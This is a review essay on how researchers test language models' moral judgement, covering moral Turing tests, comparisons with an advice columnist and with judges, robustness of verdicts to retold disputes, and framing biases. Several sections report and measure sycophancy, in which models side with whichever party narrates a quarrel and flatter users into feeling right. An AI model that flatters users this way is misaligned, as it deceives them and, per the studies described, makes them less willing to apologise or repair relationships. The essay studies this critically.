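*From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) raises a different objection, that a sycophantic model's answers can match the population's views overall while each user hears only their own opinion repeated. Suppose a man asks whether he was right to stop speaking to his sister, and the model says yes. The sister asks whether he was wrong, and it says yes to her too. Together, the two answers match an evenly divided public, but neither sibling has learned that anyone disagrees. The paper argues that models should keep disagreement visible in each conversation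 and change their position only when someone gives them a reason.

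## Moral Turing tests, in which people rate a machine's moral reasoning

Unlike Delphi, which gave verdicts without reasons, today's language models explain their verdicts, and researchers have asked people to compare these explanations with human ones. Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser proposed a moral Turing test in 2000, before these models existed. In their test, the conversation is about morality and a judge must say which party is the machine. They suggested that if judges couldn't tell, the machine would count as morally intelligent under some definitions.

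A machine could fail this test by being better than people. If most people make excuses for a friend who cheated in an exam and the machine doesn't, the judge will recognise it by its fairness. Allen and his co-authors therefore also described a comparative test, in which the judge decides whose answers are more moral. The machine passes if its answers are judged at least as moral as the human's.

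Thomas Arnold and Matthias Scheutz objected in 2016 that imitating people is the wrong standard for ethics, because a machine could pass by deceiving the judge or copying bad reasoning. Suppose the landlords in a town routinely turn away single mothers. A program that reproduced their reasoning perfectly would pass the original test, and it would pass the comparative test by tying with them. Arnold and Scheutz wanted designers to build systems whose reasoning people can verify in advance. That would be a better basis for trust, but it is hard to achieve with language models because researchers can so far trace only part of their reasoning. Comparing a model with people is still useful for finding out whether its advice is worse than the advice someone would otherwise get.

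### GPT-4 against philosophy students

Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) tried both tests on GPT-4 in *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*. Of the 299 US adults who completed the survey, 286 passed the attention and comprehension checks. Each read ten pairs of short passages explaining why an action was or wasn't wrong. Five of the actions were moral offences, such as robbing a man at gunpoint, and five only broke conventions, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. GPT-4 wrote one passage in each pair. The other was the answer the researchers judged best from 68 undergraduates in an introductory philosophy course.

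At first the participants didn't know that a machine was involved, and only seven guessed. For each pair, they said which author seemed more virtuous, fair, intelligent and so on, or that they had no preference. They favoured GPT-4 on seven of the ten measures, with no clear difference in compassion, emotion or bias.

The preference was modest. On average, participants agreed with GPT-4 on 2.1 more of the ten pairs than with the student. For someone who always stated a preference, that means choosing GPT-4 about six times and the student about four. The difference was 3.0 pairs for intelligence but only 1.2 for virtue.

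The researchers then told participants that a chatbot had written one passage in each pair and asked them which one. Participants were right 71% of the time on average, with a range of 58% to 82% across pairs. GPT-4 therefore failed the original test, although it had passed the comparative one. Unlike the models that passed the standard Turing test, it had no instructions to sound human.

Beginners who wrote a few sentences each are easy to beat. GPT-4's passages were also 25% longer on average, and about 70% of participants said they noticed differences in length and in word choice. A reply in *Scientific Reports*, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), attributes the higher ratings to style. Several of the cases were easy, too. Nearly everyone already thinks armed robbery is wrong, so the ratings show which explanation people preferred but not whether GPT-4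 could help with a case they disagree about.

### A model against a newspaper ethicist

*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compares GPT-4o's advice with that of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who answers readers' dilemmas in the New York Times column The Ethicist. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas. They found GPT-4o's advice slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, and about equally nuanced. An earlier experiment with 501 US adults produced a similar result when comparing GPT-3.5 Turbo with ordinary people.

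Participants in both experiments often recognised the AI's text. GPT-4o also used more moral and positive words than Appiah, which may explain part of its lead.

Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, point out that GPT-4o may have trained on some of the columns, which is another weakness. They used 20 dilemmas that the newspaper published after GPT-4's release, and showed the model one of Appiah's replies so it would match his style. Their 187 participants included academics, clergy, business students and people recruited online.

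Participants who rated one piece of advice at a time found GPT-4's and Appiah's about equally useful. The estimated difference was 0.11 points in GPT-4's favour on a seven-point scale, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.26 to 0.48. Those who saw both pieces of advice chose GPT-4's 57% of the time. Online participants chose it 59.6% of the time and experts 55.5%, but only eleven experts made this comparison, so their result is compatible with no preference.

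Marcus, the critic of language models, objected to such comparisons in Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*. A rater who reads quickly may reject a conclusion that Appiah reached after long thought, and Marcus sees no reason to trust the average of such ratings over Appiah. Using expert raters partly answers this objection. But Christian Terwiesch, one of the researchers, told the magazine that GPT-4 had learned from earlier columns "to pretend to be Dr. Appiah", and experts will also give high ratings to an imitation that is good enough.

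### How beliefs about the source affect agreement

In *A moral Turing test*, Garcia, Qian (of Google DeepMind) and Palminteri (2026) studied whether people agree less with an answer when they think a machine wrote it. They collected answers to 60 questions from 30 people and two versions of GPT-3.5. Some questions involved direct harm, such as pushing a man off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley that would kill five people. Others involved indirect harm, such as diverting the trolley towards one person, and the rest had no moral stakes. Another 230 people then judged about 46 answers each and earned a five-cent bonus for every source they identified correctly.

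They identified the source 64% of the time when the answers came from people and the older model, and 71% with the newer one. The researchers had GPT-3.5 rewrite the older model's answers to be short, simple and occasionally misspelled. Accuracy on the dilemmas about direct harm then fell below 60%, which was still better than guessing.

Participants had no overall preference for human answers. They agreed more with the human answers on questions without moral stakes, and more with the models' answers on dilemmas about direct harm. But they agreed less with answers they believed came from AI, regardless of the actual source.

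Garcia and colleagues interpret this as a bias against AI. However, participants guessed the sources themselves, so their reactions to the answers could also have influenced their guesses. For example, someone who finds an answer cold may conclude that a machine wrote it. Participants did associate AI with words like "save" and "lives", which suggest weighing harms against benefits. Yet these models were no more willing than people to sacrifice one person for several.

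Meincke and colleagues avoided this problem in a second experiment by deciding at random which participants would learn the source. The 642 participants considered five of the Ethicist dilemmas each:

| What participants saw | Share of choices for the AI |
|---|---|
| The dilemma only | 27.4% |
| Both pieces of advice, with their sources | 46.8% |
| Both pieces of advice, without their sources | 53.7% |

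GPT-4 scored about seven points lower when the sources were named. Reading the advice made a larger difference, although the first group was asked a slightly different question, about which adviser they would prefer. Landes, Francis and Everett, in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, similarly found that participants considered human advisers more trustworthy but were equally persuaded by language models. People who say they distrust AI on moral questions may therefore still follow its advice.

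### Why high ratings don't show validity

A judgement is valid if the right considerations produced it, but raters see only the final answer. Length, polish and a confident tone can make the writer seem like an expert. Scientific American's *Please Don't Take Moral Advice from ChatGPT* cites research that people are more likely to take advice from someone they see as an expert, and notes that they can misjudge who is an expert.

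The evidence on style is mixed. Garcia and colleagues found that an answer's length and typos affected people's guesses about its source but didn't predict whether they agreed with it. Yet when the researchers made the older model's answers shorter and rougher, its advantage on dilemmas about direct harm disappeared. The rewriting may also have removed some of the reasons, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the change in style or the missing reasons made the difference.

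Post-training already rewards answers that people rate highly, so a test based on ratings measures something close to what the models were trained to do. Good results show that the training worked, but the raters may have rewarded the wrong things in both the training and the test.

Raters can also overlook the same things a model does. Suppose a woman asks whether she should move her father, who has early dementia, into a care home. The model gives a kind, well-organised answer about safety, cost and her exhaustion, but doesn't suggest asking him what he wants. Raters who also forget about his wishes won't notice the omission. They may well forget, because the model learned what to consider from text by people like them.

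### Performance, competence and imitated reasoning

In February 2026 Julia Haas of Google DeepMind, the philosopher Joshua May and their co-authors published a roadmap in *Nature* for testing moral competence. They want tests to show whether a model reaches its answers for morally relevant reasons, because acceptable answers alone don't show competence. May told UAB Reporter that talk of moral expertise in AI "presumes a capacity that we don't have tests for". He doesn't think current models are morally competent, but thinks future ones might be.

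The distinction matters most when a model faces cases that nobody has checked. A model might allocate a thousand organs acceptably because each case resembled one in its training text. If the next case looks familiar but differs in a crucial way, we can't predict from the model's record what it will do. A model that responded to the relevant reasons would be more likely to notice the difference.

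One obstacle is that a model can imitate moral reasoning without reasoning morally, which Haas and her co-authors call the facsimile problem. If a dilemma appears in the training text, a good answer to it could come from either imitation or moral reasoning. They therefore call for new, adversarial cases, designed so that a model can't succeed by giving the answer people seem to want.

Moral questions also involve many considerations, whose importance depends on the context. The roadmap proposes changing details of each case, some that matter morally and some that don't, to see whether the model can tell them apart.

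Differences in values between cultures are harder to deal with. The researchers don't think a clever test can remove them, and suggest an international effort to develop tests for particular cultures. An early program called MedEthEx shows the problem with using a single answer key. A medical ethicist trained it by rating how strongly four duties, such as justice and respect for autonomy, applied in each case, and by saying which response was right. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* points out that the program couldn't learn from two ethicists who disagreed, and could only approximate the advice of the one who trained it. Similarly, a test based on one ethicist's answers would measure agreement with that ethicist.

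### An adversarial case about artificial insemination

In one of the roadmap's test cases, an infertile man asks his father to donate sperm so that he and his wife can have a child. The man would then be the half-brother of the child he brings up.

This resembles incest because the woman would have a child by her father-in-law. A model that relies on the resemblance might condemn the plan and warn about inbreeding. But she and the donor aren't blood relatives and wouldn't have sex, so the usual objections to incest don't apply. A competent answer would raise other questions, such as whether anyone feels pressured, what the couple will tell the child, and what happens if the grandfather later wants a say as a parent. It might still advise against the plan because of these concerns.

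A single good answer could be luck. A tester could therefore change one detail at a time, asking about each version in a new conversation:

| Change to the original case | What a competent model should do |
|---|---|
| The donor is the wife's own father | Warn about inbreeding, because the donor and the mother are now close relatives |
| The wife agreed only after months of pressure from the family | Object more strongly, because her consent is in doubt |
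| The donor is a stranger | Drop the concerns about the grandfather's role |
| The appointment is on Tuesday instead of Monday | Give the same answer |

A model that associates sperm donation within a family with incest would warn about inbreeding in both the original case and the first variation. A model that approves of fertility treatment whenever adults consent would miss the danger in the first variation. Testing the original case and the variations together would expose both shortcuts. But the original is now in *Nature*, so future models may train on it and on discussions of the right answer. Testers will therefore have to keep inventing new cases.

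### When models must find the relevant facts themselves

Few existing tests are this demanding. All but one of the 69 papers that Snoswell and colleagues surveyed required models to give verdicts, but only 33 required justifications. Just three tested whether a model recognised that it needed to know more, and only one required the model to pick out the relevant facts itself from a raw stream of information.

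Kilov and colleagues measured how much this help matters. They gave six models 12 published dilemmas, then 12 new ones with irrelevant details included and morally loaded language removed. In each experiment, nearly 600 laypeople compared pairs of answers and said which did better at tasks such as identifying the relevant features. From these choices, the researchers calculated a score β for each model, with the lay human answers fixed at zero. The probability that raters prefer a model's answer to the human one is

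P = 1 / (1 + e^(−β)).

For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored −0.35 at identifying the relevant features of the new dilemmas, so its answer would win about 41% of the time. The scores for all six models on this task give these probabilities:

| Model | Published dilemmas | New dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | No clear difference from humans |
| o1 | 56% | No clear difference from humans |
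| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No clear difference from humans | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | No clear difference from humans | No clear difference from humans |

Four models had a clear advantage on the published dilemmas, but none kept it on the new ones. Even on the new dilemmas, however, the models attached reasons to the features and drew conclusions about as well as people did. This suggests that their main difficulty was noticing what mattered. That would be a serious weakness in an adviser, since people who ask for advice often don't know which details are important.

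The results probably make the models look somewhat worse than they would in a comparison with a typical person, because the researchers had several people answer each dilemma and used only the best answer. They also had GPT-4o rewrite the new dilemmas, which may have given it an advantage over the other models.

The study also relies on lay ratings, which have the problems described above. Raters scored professional philosophers' answers no higher than laypeople's. Philosophers may be no better at everyday dilemmas, or the raters may not recognise better reasoning. If the raters can't recognise it, their scores, high or low, are weak evidence about the models too.

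### Would people pass a strict test?

Defenders of language models can reply that people would also fail a strict test of moral competence. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues told students about a brother and sister who sleep together once, using two kinds of contraception. Most students condemned what the pair did, and some cited the danger of inbreeding, although the researchers had written the story to exclude that danger. Those students made the same mistake as a model that warns about inbreeding when a man's father donates sperm for the man's wife.

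This is a good reply to anyone who dismisses a model for failing a standard that few people meet, but it is a weaker argument for relying on the model. We know a good deal about how people go wrong, and can look for signs of tiredness, self-interest or prejudice, but a model may fail where we wouldn't think to look. Its mistakes can also spread further. If one doctor overlooks a patient's wishes, a colleague may notice, but if every hospital in a region uses the same model, they may all overlook the same thing.

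A fairer comparison would give people and models the same unfamiliar cases, make the same changes to them, and count how often each responds to the changes that matter and ignores the rest. Researchers would still have to decide which changes matter, but reasonable people would agree about many of them, such as a change to the day of the appointment. If a model did clearly better than doctors on such a test, its imperfect score would be a poor reason to prefer the doctors' judgement.

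## Whether a verdict survives a retelling: tests on everyday disputes

In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) tested whether a model's moral verdict depends on how someone tells the story. They took 2,939 disputes from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole", where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. They retold each dispute in eleven ways and asked four language models (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen 2.5) who was to blame. A model could blame the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or decline to give a verdict. The disputes date from early 2025, which made it less likely that they were in the models' training data.

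### Eleven ways to retell a dispute

Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rewrote the stories. It made three kinds of change:

- Surface edits removed a sentence, changed a trivial detail or added an irrelevant one, such as that the weather was unusually warm.
- Changes of point of view turned the post into an ordinary first-person account ending "Am I at fault?", or into a third-person account of "the main person".
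- Persuasion cues added a line meant to shift blame towards or away from the narrator, such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted".

Gemini had instructions to preserve the conflict in each story. Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewritten stories and judged that all 100 preserved it, though 6% had minor faults such as a shift in tone. With no failures in 100, as many as 3% of all the rewrites could still have altered the conflict, but that is too few to explain the study's larger effects.

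Each model judged every original story three times, and the researchers used its majority verdict as the reference. They then collected 129,156 verdicts on the altered stories and counted how many differed from the reference.

### Why a flip rate needs a baseline

Surface edits changed 7.5% of verdicts. The models also changed some verdicts when given the same story again, because their output is partly random, so the edits may not have caused all of these changes.

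GPT-4.1 changed its verdict after 7.3% of the surface edits and DeepSeek after 8.2%. Given the identical story three times, GPT-4.1 gave mixed verdicts on 3.9% of the disputes and DeepSeek on 13.4%. DeepSeek's changes may therefore have had nothing to do with the edits, so the similar rates may not mean that the two models are equally sensitive to irrelevant details.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that surface flips fall within the models' self-disagreement, which ranged from about 4% to 13%. This is slightly too generous to the models. A dispute counts as self-disagreement if any of three runs differs from the others, but it counts as a flip only if one particular run differs from the majority. Suppose a model wavers between two verdicts and gives the less likely one with probability *p*. The chance that three runs are mixed is

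3*p*(1 − *p*).

If *p* is small, this is about 3*p*, while a fourth run would depart from the majority with a probability of only about *p*. If *p* is 0.5, the two chances are 75% and 50%. Judging the unchanged story a fourth time should therefore produce between a third and two-thirds as many flips as the self-disagreement figure suggests:

| Model | Mixed verdicts in three runs | Flips expected with no change | Flips after surface edits | Flips after a change of point of view |
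|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 1.3–2.6% | 7.3% | 17.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 2.1–4.1% | 7.1% | 22.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 9.8% | 3.3–6.5% | 7.6% | 30.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 4.5–8.9% | 8.2% | 27.0% |

On this estimate, irrelevant edits changed a few verdicts in every hundred for GPT-4.1 and Claude, while chance could explain all the changes in DeepSeek's verdicts after such edits. Changing the point of view flipped 24.3% of verdicts on average, far above the baseline for every model.

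Persuasion cues flipped 10.8% of verdicts, and not always in the intended direction. One man asked whether he was wrong to question his girlfriend's request for a cup of Earl Grey, which he did because caffeine gives her severe anxiety. Three of the four models blamed nobody. When the rewrite replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four blamed him. The new sentence adds no facts about what happened, though a friend might also think less of a man who insists on his innocence.

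Close cases like this one were the least stable. Verdicts that blamed only the other party flipped 8.9% of the time, and those that blamed everyone or no one flipped much more often. Most flips (58%) changed whether the narrator was blamed at all.

### Does the point of view carry information?

Defenders of the models can say that it matters who tells a story. When a man describes his own quarrel, a careful listener allows for what he may have left out, and his asking whether he was wrong suggests that he has doubts. A neutral narrator removes both clues, so a good judge might reach a different verdict. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva accept part of this, and note that a rewrite can subtly change how deliberate someone's behaviour seems.

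The change of narrator seems to explain only a small part of the effect. The first-person version changed 21.3% of verdicts, even though the same person was telling the story and asking for a judgement. The third-person version changed 27.3%.

However, the first-person version changed the question. A woman who forgets to latch a gate is at fault when the neighbour's dog escapes, but few people would call her an asshole. The models' instructions also differed by format. Some of the 21.3% may therefore be sensible answers to a slightly different question. This is a better defence than the one about narrators, but it won't reassure many users, who probably don't consider that distinction when choosing between "Am I at fault?" and "Am I the asshole?"

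### Asking in a different way

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also varied the instructions, using a sample of 1,200 original and altered stories. In one variant, the model had to give its explanation before its verdict instead of after it. In another, the same instructions appeared in the system prompt, the text that a developer sets before a conversation begins. Verdicts from these two methods and the standard one agreed only 67.6% of the time.

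Agreement would probably be higher on typical posts. The researchers balanced the sample so that each of the four kinds of blame made up a quarter of it, but 55.6% of the verdicts on the original posts blamed only the other party, and verdicts of that kind are the most stable. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found similar sensitivity to even smaller changes, such as labelling two options "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2".

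The largest change came when the models received only the story, with no instructions or list of verdicts. They blamed the narrator in 9.2% of cases, down from 38.2% with the standard instructions, and tended to offer sympathy and practical advice instead. Another model sorted these free answers into categories, which is difficult. Two people who sorted 100 of them chose the same category only 66.1% of the time, but they agreed 88.7% of the time on whether the narrator was to blame, so the drop is probably real. The drop matters because people who ask a chatbot about a quarrel rarely give it a list of permitted verdicts.

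Reasoning before answering helped little. Four reasoning models, including o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, still flipped their verdicts 19.4% of the time when the instructions changed. All the models in the study date from 2024 and 2025, and nobody appears to have published the same retelling test for the leading models of late 2026. There are newer results on sycophancy, a related problem.

### Siding with whoever tells the story

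A model that always told narrators they were right would have a flip rate of zero in every test that retells the story from the same narrator's side. To detect such a model, researchers also have to test it on the other party's version.

Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, did this with 1,591 disputes from the same forum. In each original post, the forum had decided that the narrator was not in the wrong. GPT-4o rewrote the story as the other party might tell it, and the tested models judged whether the narrator of each version was in the wrong. A model that cleared both narrators had agreed with whoever was speaking. In one pair, a 15-year-old is angry that their mother went out for drinks without making dinner, and in the retelling the mother asks about her "much-needed night" with colleagues.

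On average, the eleven models cleared both narrators in 48% of the disputes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash each did so in 15%, GPT-5 in 22%, GPT-4o in 40% and the small Llama-3-8B in 68%. Telling the story in the third person barely helped. GPT-4o's rate fell to 35%, and a larger Llama model's rose from 67% to 68%.

These figures probably overstate the problem. Sometimes neither party is in the wrong, but the test allows only two answers, so a model that finds neither at fault has to clear both. The rewrites also introduce errors. *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks* (Wang, 2026) found that 52% of the rewritten stories had lost important details, and that using only the faithful ones lowered the measured rate by 13 percentage points. Even so, the test is more direct than others. *FIGS* (2026) criticises ELEPHANT's separate scores for single replies because they count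 warmth as sycophancy, and a kind reply can still tell someone they were wrong.

In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) repeated the two-sided test on newer models in May 2026, using 1,000 of the disputes. They reached each model both through the interface developers use to build programs, which most earlier studies used, and through the website ordinary people use.

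| Model | Cleared both narrators (developer interface) | Cleared both narrators (public website) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22% | 38% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 20% | 45% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82% | 43% |

Three of the four models were roughly twice as sycophantic on the website. This may be because companies often add instructions there to make a chatbot warmer, but the study can't confirm it, and DeepSeek showed the opposite pattern. Compared with the older models that Cheng, Yu and their co-authors tested through developer interfaces, Gemini's rate is somewhat lower, but the rates for Claude and DeepSeek are higher. These results don't clearly show that newer models side with the narrator less.

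Klem and Peters switched reasoning off or set it low where they could. Reasoning might reduce the problem, since Wang measured a rate of 49% for the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 and 66% for DeepSeek V3.

The website gave the same result all three times for 91.4% of the disputes. A user who checked the advice by asking again would therefore usually get the same answer, even when the model would also have agreed with the other side. Opening a new conversation and describing the quarrel from the other person's side would be a more informative check.

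Researchers still disagree about why models behave this way. Cheng, Yu and their co-authors examined datasets of paired answers that developers use in post-training and found that the preferred answers were more validating and less direct, which suggests that people's preferences teach models to flatter. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), which measured sycophancy at successive stages of training, disputes this explanation.

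### What flattering advice does to people

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people on how such advice affects those who receive it. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute in which the forum had found them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a model that did one or the other.

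Participants who received the flattering advice felt more in the right, by 2.0 and 1.5 points on a seven-point scale in the imagined disputes and by 1.0 in the real ones. They were also less willing to apologise or make amends, by 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5 points respectively. When participants wrote to the other person, 50% of those given flattering advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

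They also trusted the flattering model more, were more inclined to use it again, and often described it as "objective" or "fair". Telling people the advice came from an AI lowered their opinion of it but didn't reduce its effect on their judgement.

The experiments included no neutral advice, so they can't show how much of the difference came from flattery and how much from criticism. They also measured intentions shortly after the advice, not whether participants later made up with the other person. In the real conflicts, nobody knew who had been right, so some participants may have had good reason to feel they were right and no reason to apologise. The imagined disputes avoid that problem, and they showed larger effects.

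### A preference for doing nothing, and for saying no

Models can also lean towards a particular kind of answer, whoever is asking. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, compared models with people on dilemmas in which someone could act or do nothing. They first gave 22 dilemmas to a representative sample of 285 Americans. The models were more altruistic than the participants when self-interest conflicted with the common good, and more likely to recommend doing nothing when breaking a moral rule would have better consequences.

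This bias towards inaction is not always a fault, since many ethical traditions hold that causing harm is worse than allowing it. A second bias is harder to defend. In an experiment with 474 people, Cheung and colleagues found that most models were biased towards answering "no", so their advice changed with the wording of the question. Suppose a woman has seen a colleague steal from the till. She asks a model whether she should report him, and it says no. If she instead asks whether she should keep quiet, it says no again, which means she should report him. People didn't show this bias, and neither did GPT-4o, according to *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, an earlier version of the paper.

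A third study, with 491 people, used everyday dilemmas instead of the usual life-and-death cases. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports that the models again showed both biases, while the participants showed neither. These models were available by mid-2025 and have since been replaced, so the biases may now be larger or smaller.

### Training a model to be consistent

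Training can make a model more consistent without improving its verdicts. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) trained Gemma-4 4B, a small Google model, to argue well about moral dilemmas, on the theory that a model that argues better will also judge better.

The study used 156 dilemmas from nineteenth-century novels. A logic program checked that each one involved two duties that nobody could fulfil together. For each dilemma, the model wrote eight answers based on an assigned ethical theory. It then judged which answer was better argued in each of the 28 possible pairs, reading each pair in both orders. If its preference changed with the order, the pair counted as a tie. Training reinforced the answers that won most often.

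The researchers then tested the model on other material. For comparison, they also gave the untrained model four carefully chosen examples in its prompt:

| Measure | Before training | After training | Four examples instead of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed its verdict when the options were in reverse order | 14.3% | 6.6% | 2.1% |
| Cleared both narrators | 45.3% | 44.0% | 26.8% |
| Accepted the narrator's framing of the situation | 5.2% | 7.5% | 29.0% |
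| Chose the correct moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% | – |

Training more than halved the flips caused by the order of the options, but the model sided with both parties almost as often as before. Someone who tested only the order of the options would have concluded that its moral judgement had improved. The trained model sounded more decisive, using more words like "must" and "should", and was less likely to question the narrator's description of events. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching a verdict reaches one in the easiest way, by accepting the user's premises.

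The experiment used one small model and trained each version once, although two variants of the training produced the same pattern. It also doesn't show that sycophancy resists all training, because the reward did nothing to discourage it. Cheng, Yu and their co-authors did train models on choices between values, and a model trained to favour responsibility did best, with a rate of 23%. The four examples in the table also reduced sycophancy considerably, but with them the model accepted the narrator's framing far more often.

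### How far wording sways people

People's verdicts also change with the wording. In an experiment published in 1981, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes for fighting a disease expected to kill 600. One would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one-third chance of saving everyone. Of the participants, 72% chose the certain option. When another group read that 400 people would die under that programme, which is the same outcome, only 22% chose it. If the two groups were alike, at least half of the participants would have answered differently had they read the other wording.

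That is about twice the rate at which language models flipped when the point of view changed. But Tversky and Kahneman designed their question to reveal the effect, while the models' rate is an average over thousands of ordinary quarrels. Other results on people are mixed. People didn't share the models' bias towards "no", but Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found that the order in which professional philosophers read moral dilemmas influenced their verdicts about as much as other people's.

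Garcia and colleagues describe another framing effect, in which both people and models are less willing to sacrifice one person to save several by pushing the victim than by diverting a trolley. This is a poor comparison for a retelling, though, because the act itself changes, and many philosophers think the difference between pushing someone and pulling a lever matters morally.

To compare people and models fairly, researchers would have to give people the same rewritten disputes, with a different group reading each version. They would also need to know how often people change their minds about an unchanged story. That is hard to measure because someone who judges the same dispute twice may remember and repeat their first answer, whereas a model in a new conversation usually has no earlier answer to remember.

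## Language models in the role of judge

Nobody seems to have given people and language models the same retold Reddit disputes, but researchers have given judges and a language model the same legal appeal. Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, gave 31 US federal judges one of four versions of a war crimes appeal. The judges' decisions varied with how likeable the defendant was, but not with what an earlier court had decided. Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave the same appeal to OpenAI's GPT-4o and found that its decisions varied with the earlier court's decision, but not with how likeable the defendant was.

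### One appeal, two defendants

The judges read the case on tablets during a programme at Harvard Law School and had 50 minutes to decide it. The experiment's *Online Appendix* (2026) reproduces what they read. The defendant was the top general of a country bordering Bosnia. He had sent ammunition, fuel and officers to an armed group there, knowing that it was shelling and shooting at civilians. A trial court had convicted him of aiding and abetting war crimes. Both sides agreed that he hadn't aimed his help specifically at the crimes, so the appeal depended on whether the law required that for a conviction.

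Some judges read about Ante Horvat, a Croat who expressed deep regret and later joined a reconciliation commission. Others read about Borislav Vuković, a Serb who told the court he regretted only that the war hadn't killed more of Serbia's enemies. The materials also included an earlier decision by the same appeals court. In some versions, the decision required aid to be "specifically directed" at a crime, which would clear the general. In others, it rejected that requirement. Spamann and Klöhn deliberately chose weak precedents that a judge could find reasons not to follow.

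These are the numbers of judges who upheld the conviction:

| Defendant | Precedent in his favour | Precedent against him |
|---|---|---|
| Horvat (sympathetic) | 3 of 6 | 4 of 11 |
| Vuković (unsympathetic) | 6 of 8 | All |

The judges upheld about 60% of the convictions when the precedent went against the general and 64% when it was in his favour. If they had followed the precedent, they would have upheld far more when it went against him. But they upheld only 41% of Horvat's convictions, compared with 86% of Vuković's. Law professors who predicted the results had expected the precedent to matter more than the defendant.

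The effect of sympathy is less certain than it appears from these figures. Three judges recorded as voting to overturn the conviction gave reasons for upholding it, so they probably entered the wrong answer. Correcting their votes reduces the gap to about 40 points. Two more votes to clear Horvat came from a judge who reported having too little time to decide and one who gave no reasons. With those two votes also excluded, the judges upheld 60% of Horvat's convictions and 93% of Vuković's. A gap that large would arise by chance about 8% of the time if judges treated the two men alike. The finding about precedent has more support, since *Judges in the Lab* (Spamann, 2021) again found no effect of precedent among 299 judges from seven countries.

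GPT-4o's decisions depended strongly on the precedent but not on the defendant. Posner and Saran call it a formalist, meaning a judge who applies only the legal rules. They then tried to make it decide more like the human judges. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (Posner and Saran, 2025) describes how they asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and explicitly told it to consider sympathy. *Study* (Mousicos, 2025) adds that they introduced it to legal realism, the theory that judges' decisions also depend on things outside the law. None of these attempts worked, and even when GPT-4o acknowledged the sympathetic facts, it dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

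### A car accident and two states' laws

Posner and Saran's next experiment, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), used a question with a clearer legal answer. A court in Wyoming or South Dakota hears a lawsuit over a car accident in Kansas or Nebraska and has to decide whether Kansas or Nebraska law applies. Under Wyoming's rule, the court applies the law of the place where the accident happened. South Dakota's standard gives the judge more discretion, because the court applies the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the case.

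GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro gave the legally correct answer every time, though some other models made errors. Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, had earlier given the problem to 61 federal judges. Only about half of the judges' decisions were correct, roughly what chance would produce with two laws to choose from. The study found at best weak evidence that the law influenced the judges at all, and no sign that they favoured the more sympathetic party.

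The comparison is somewhat unfair to judges. They usually have clerks who research technical questions like this one, and many may not have done such an analysis themselves for years. GPT-5's training data may also have included the 2022 paper or discussions of it. But these points don't make the judges' performance better, and a litigant whose judge had no time to check the clerk's memo would have reason to worry.

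Models are less consistent when the legal question is vague. At an event that Harvard Law School reported on, graduate student Carissa Chen described testing 16 models on 100 questions about the ordinary meaning of legal texts, using over 800,000 queries. An irrelevant remark such as "Red is the best color in the world" could affect a model's answer on whether a tomato is a vegetable. GPT-5's perfect record on one well-defined problem therefore doesn't guarantee that it will be consistent on others.

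### Is the model a better judge?

Someone who thinks judges should apply the law will prefer the model. Horvat and Vuković had done the same things, and what Vuković later said about Serbia's enemies has no bearing on whether sending the ammunition was a crime. If his remarks changed the verdict, the judges were inconsistent in the same way as language models that judge a quarrel differently when someone retells it.

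The judges' explanations support this reading. Spamann and Klöhn report that the written reasons discussed precedent, other legal arguments and policy, but not the defendants' characters. The nearest exception in the *Online Appendix* is a judge who upheld Horvat's conviction and dismissed "whatever remorse he expresses after it was over". No judge wrote that remorse was a proper ground for clearing a defendant, though any who thought so were free to give that reason.

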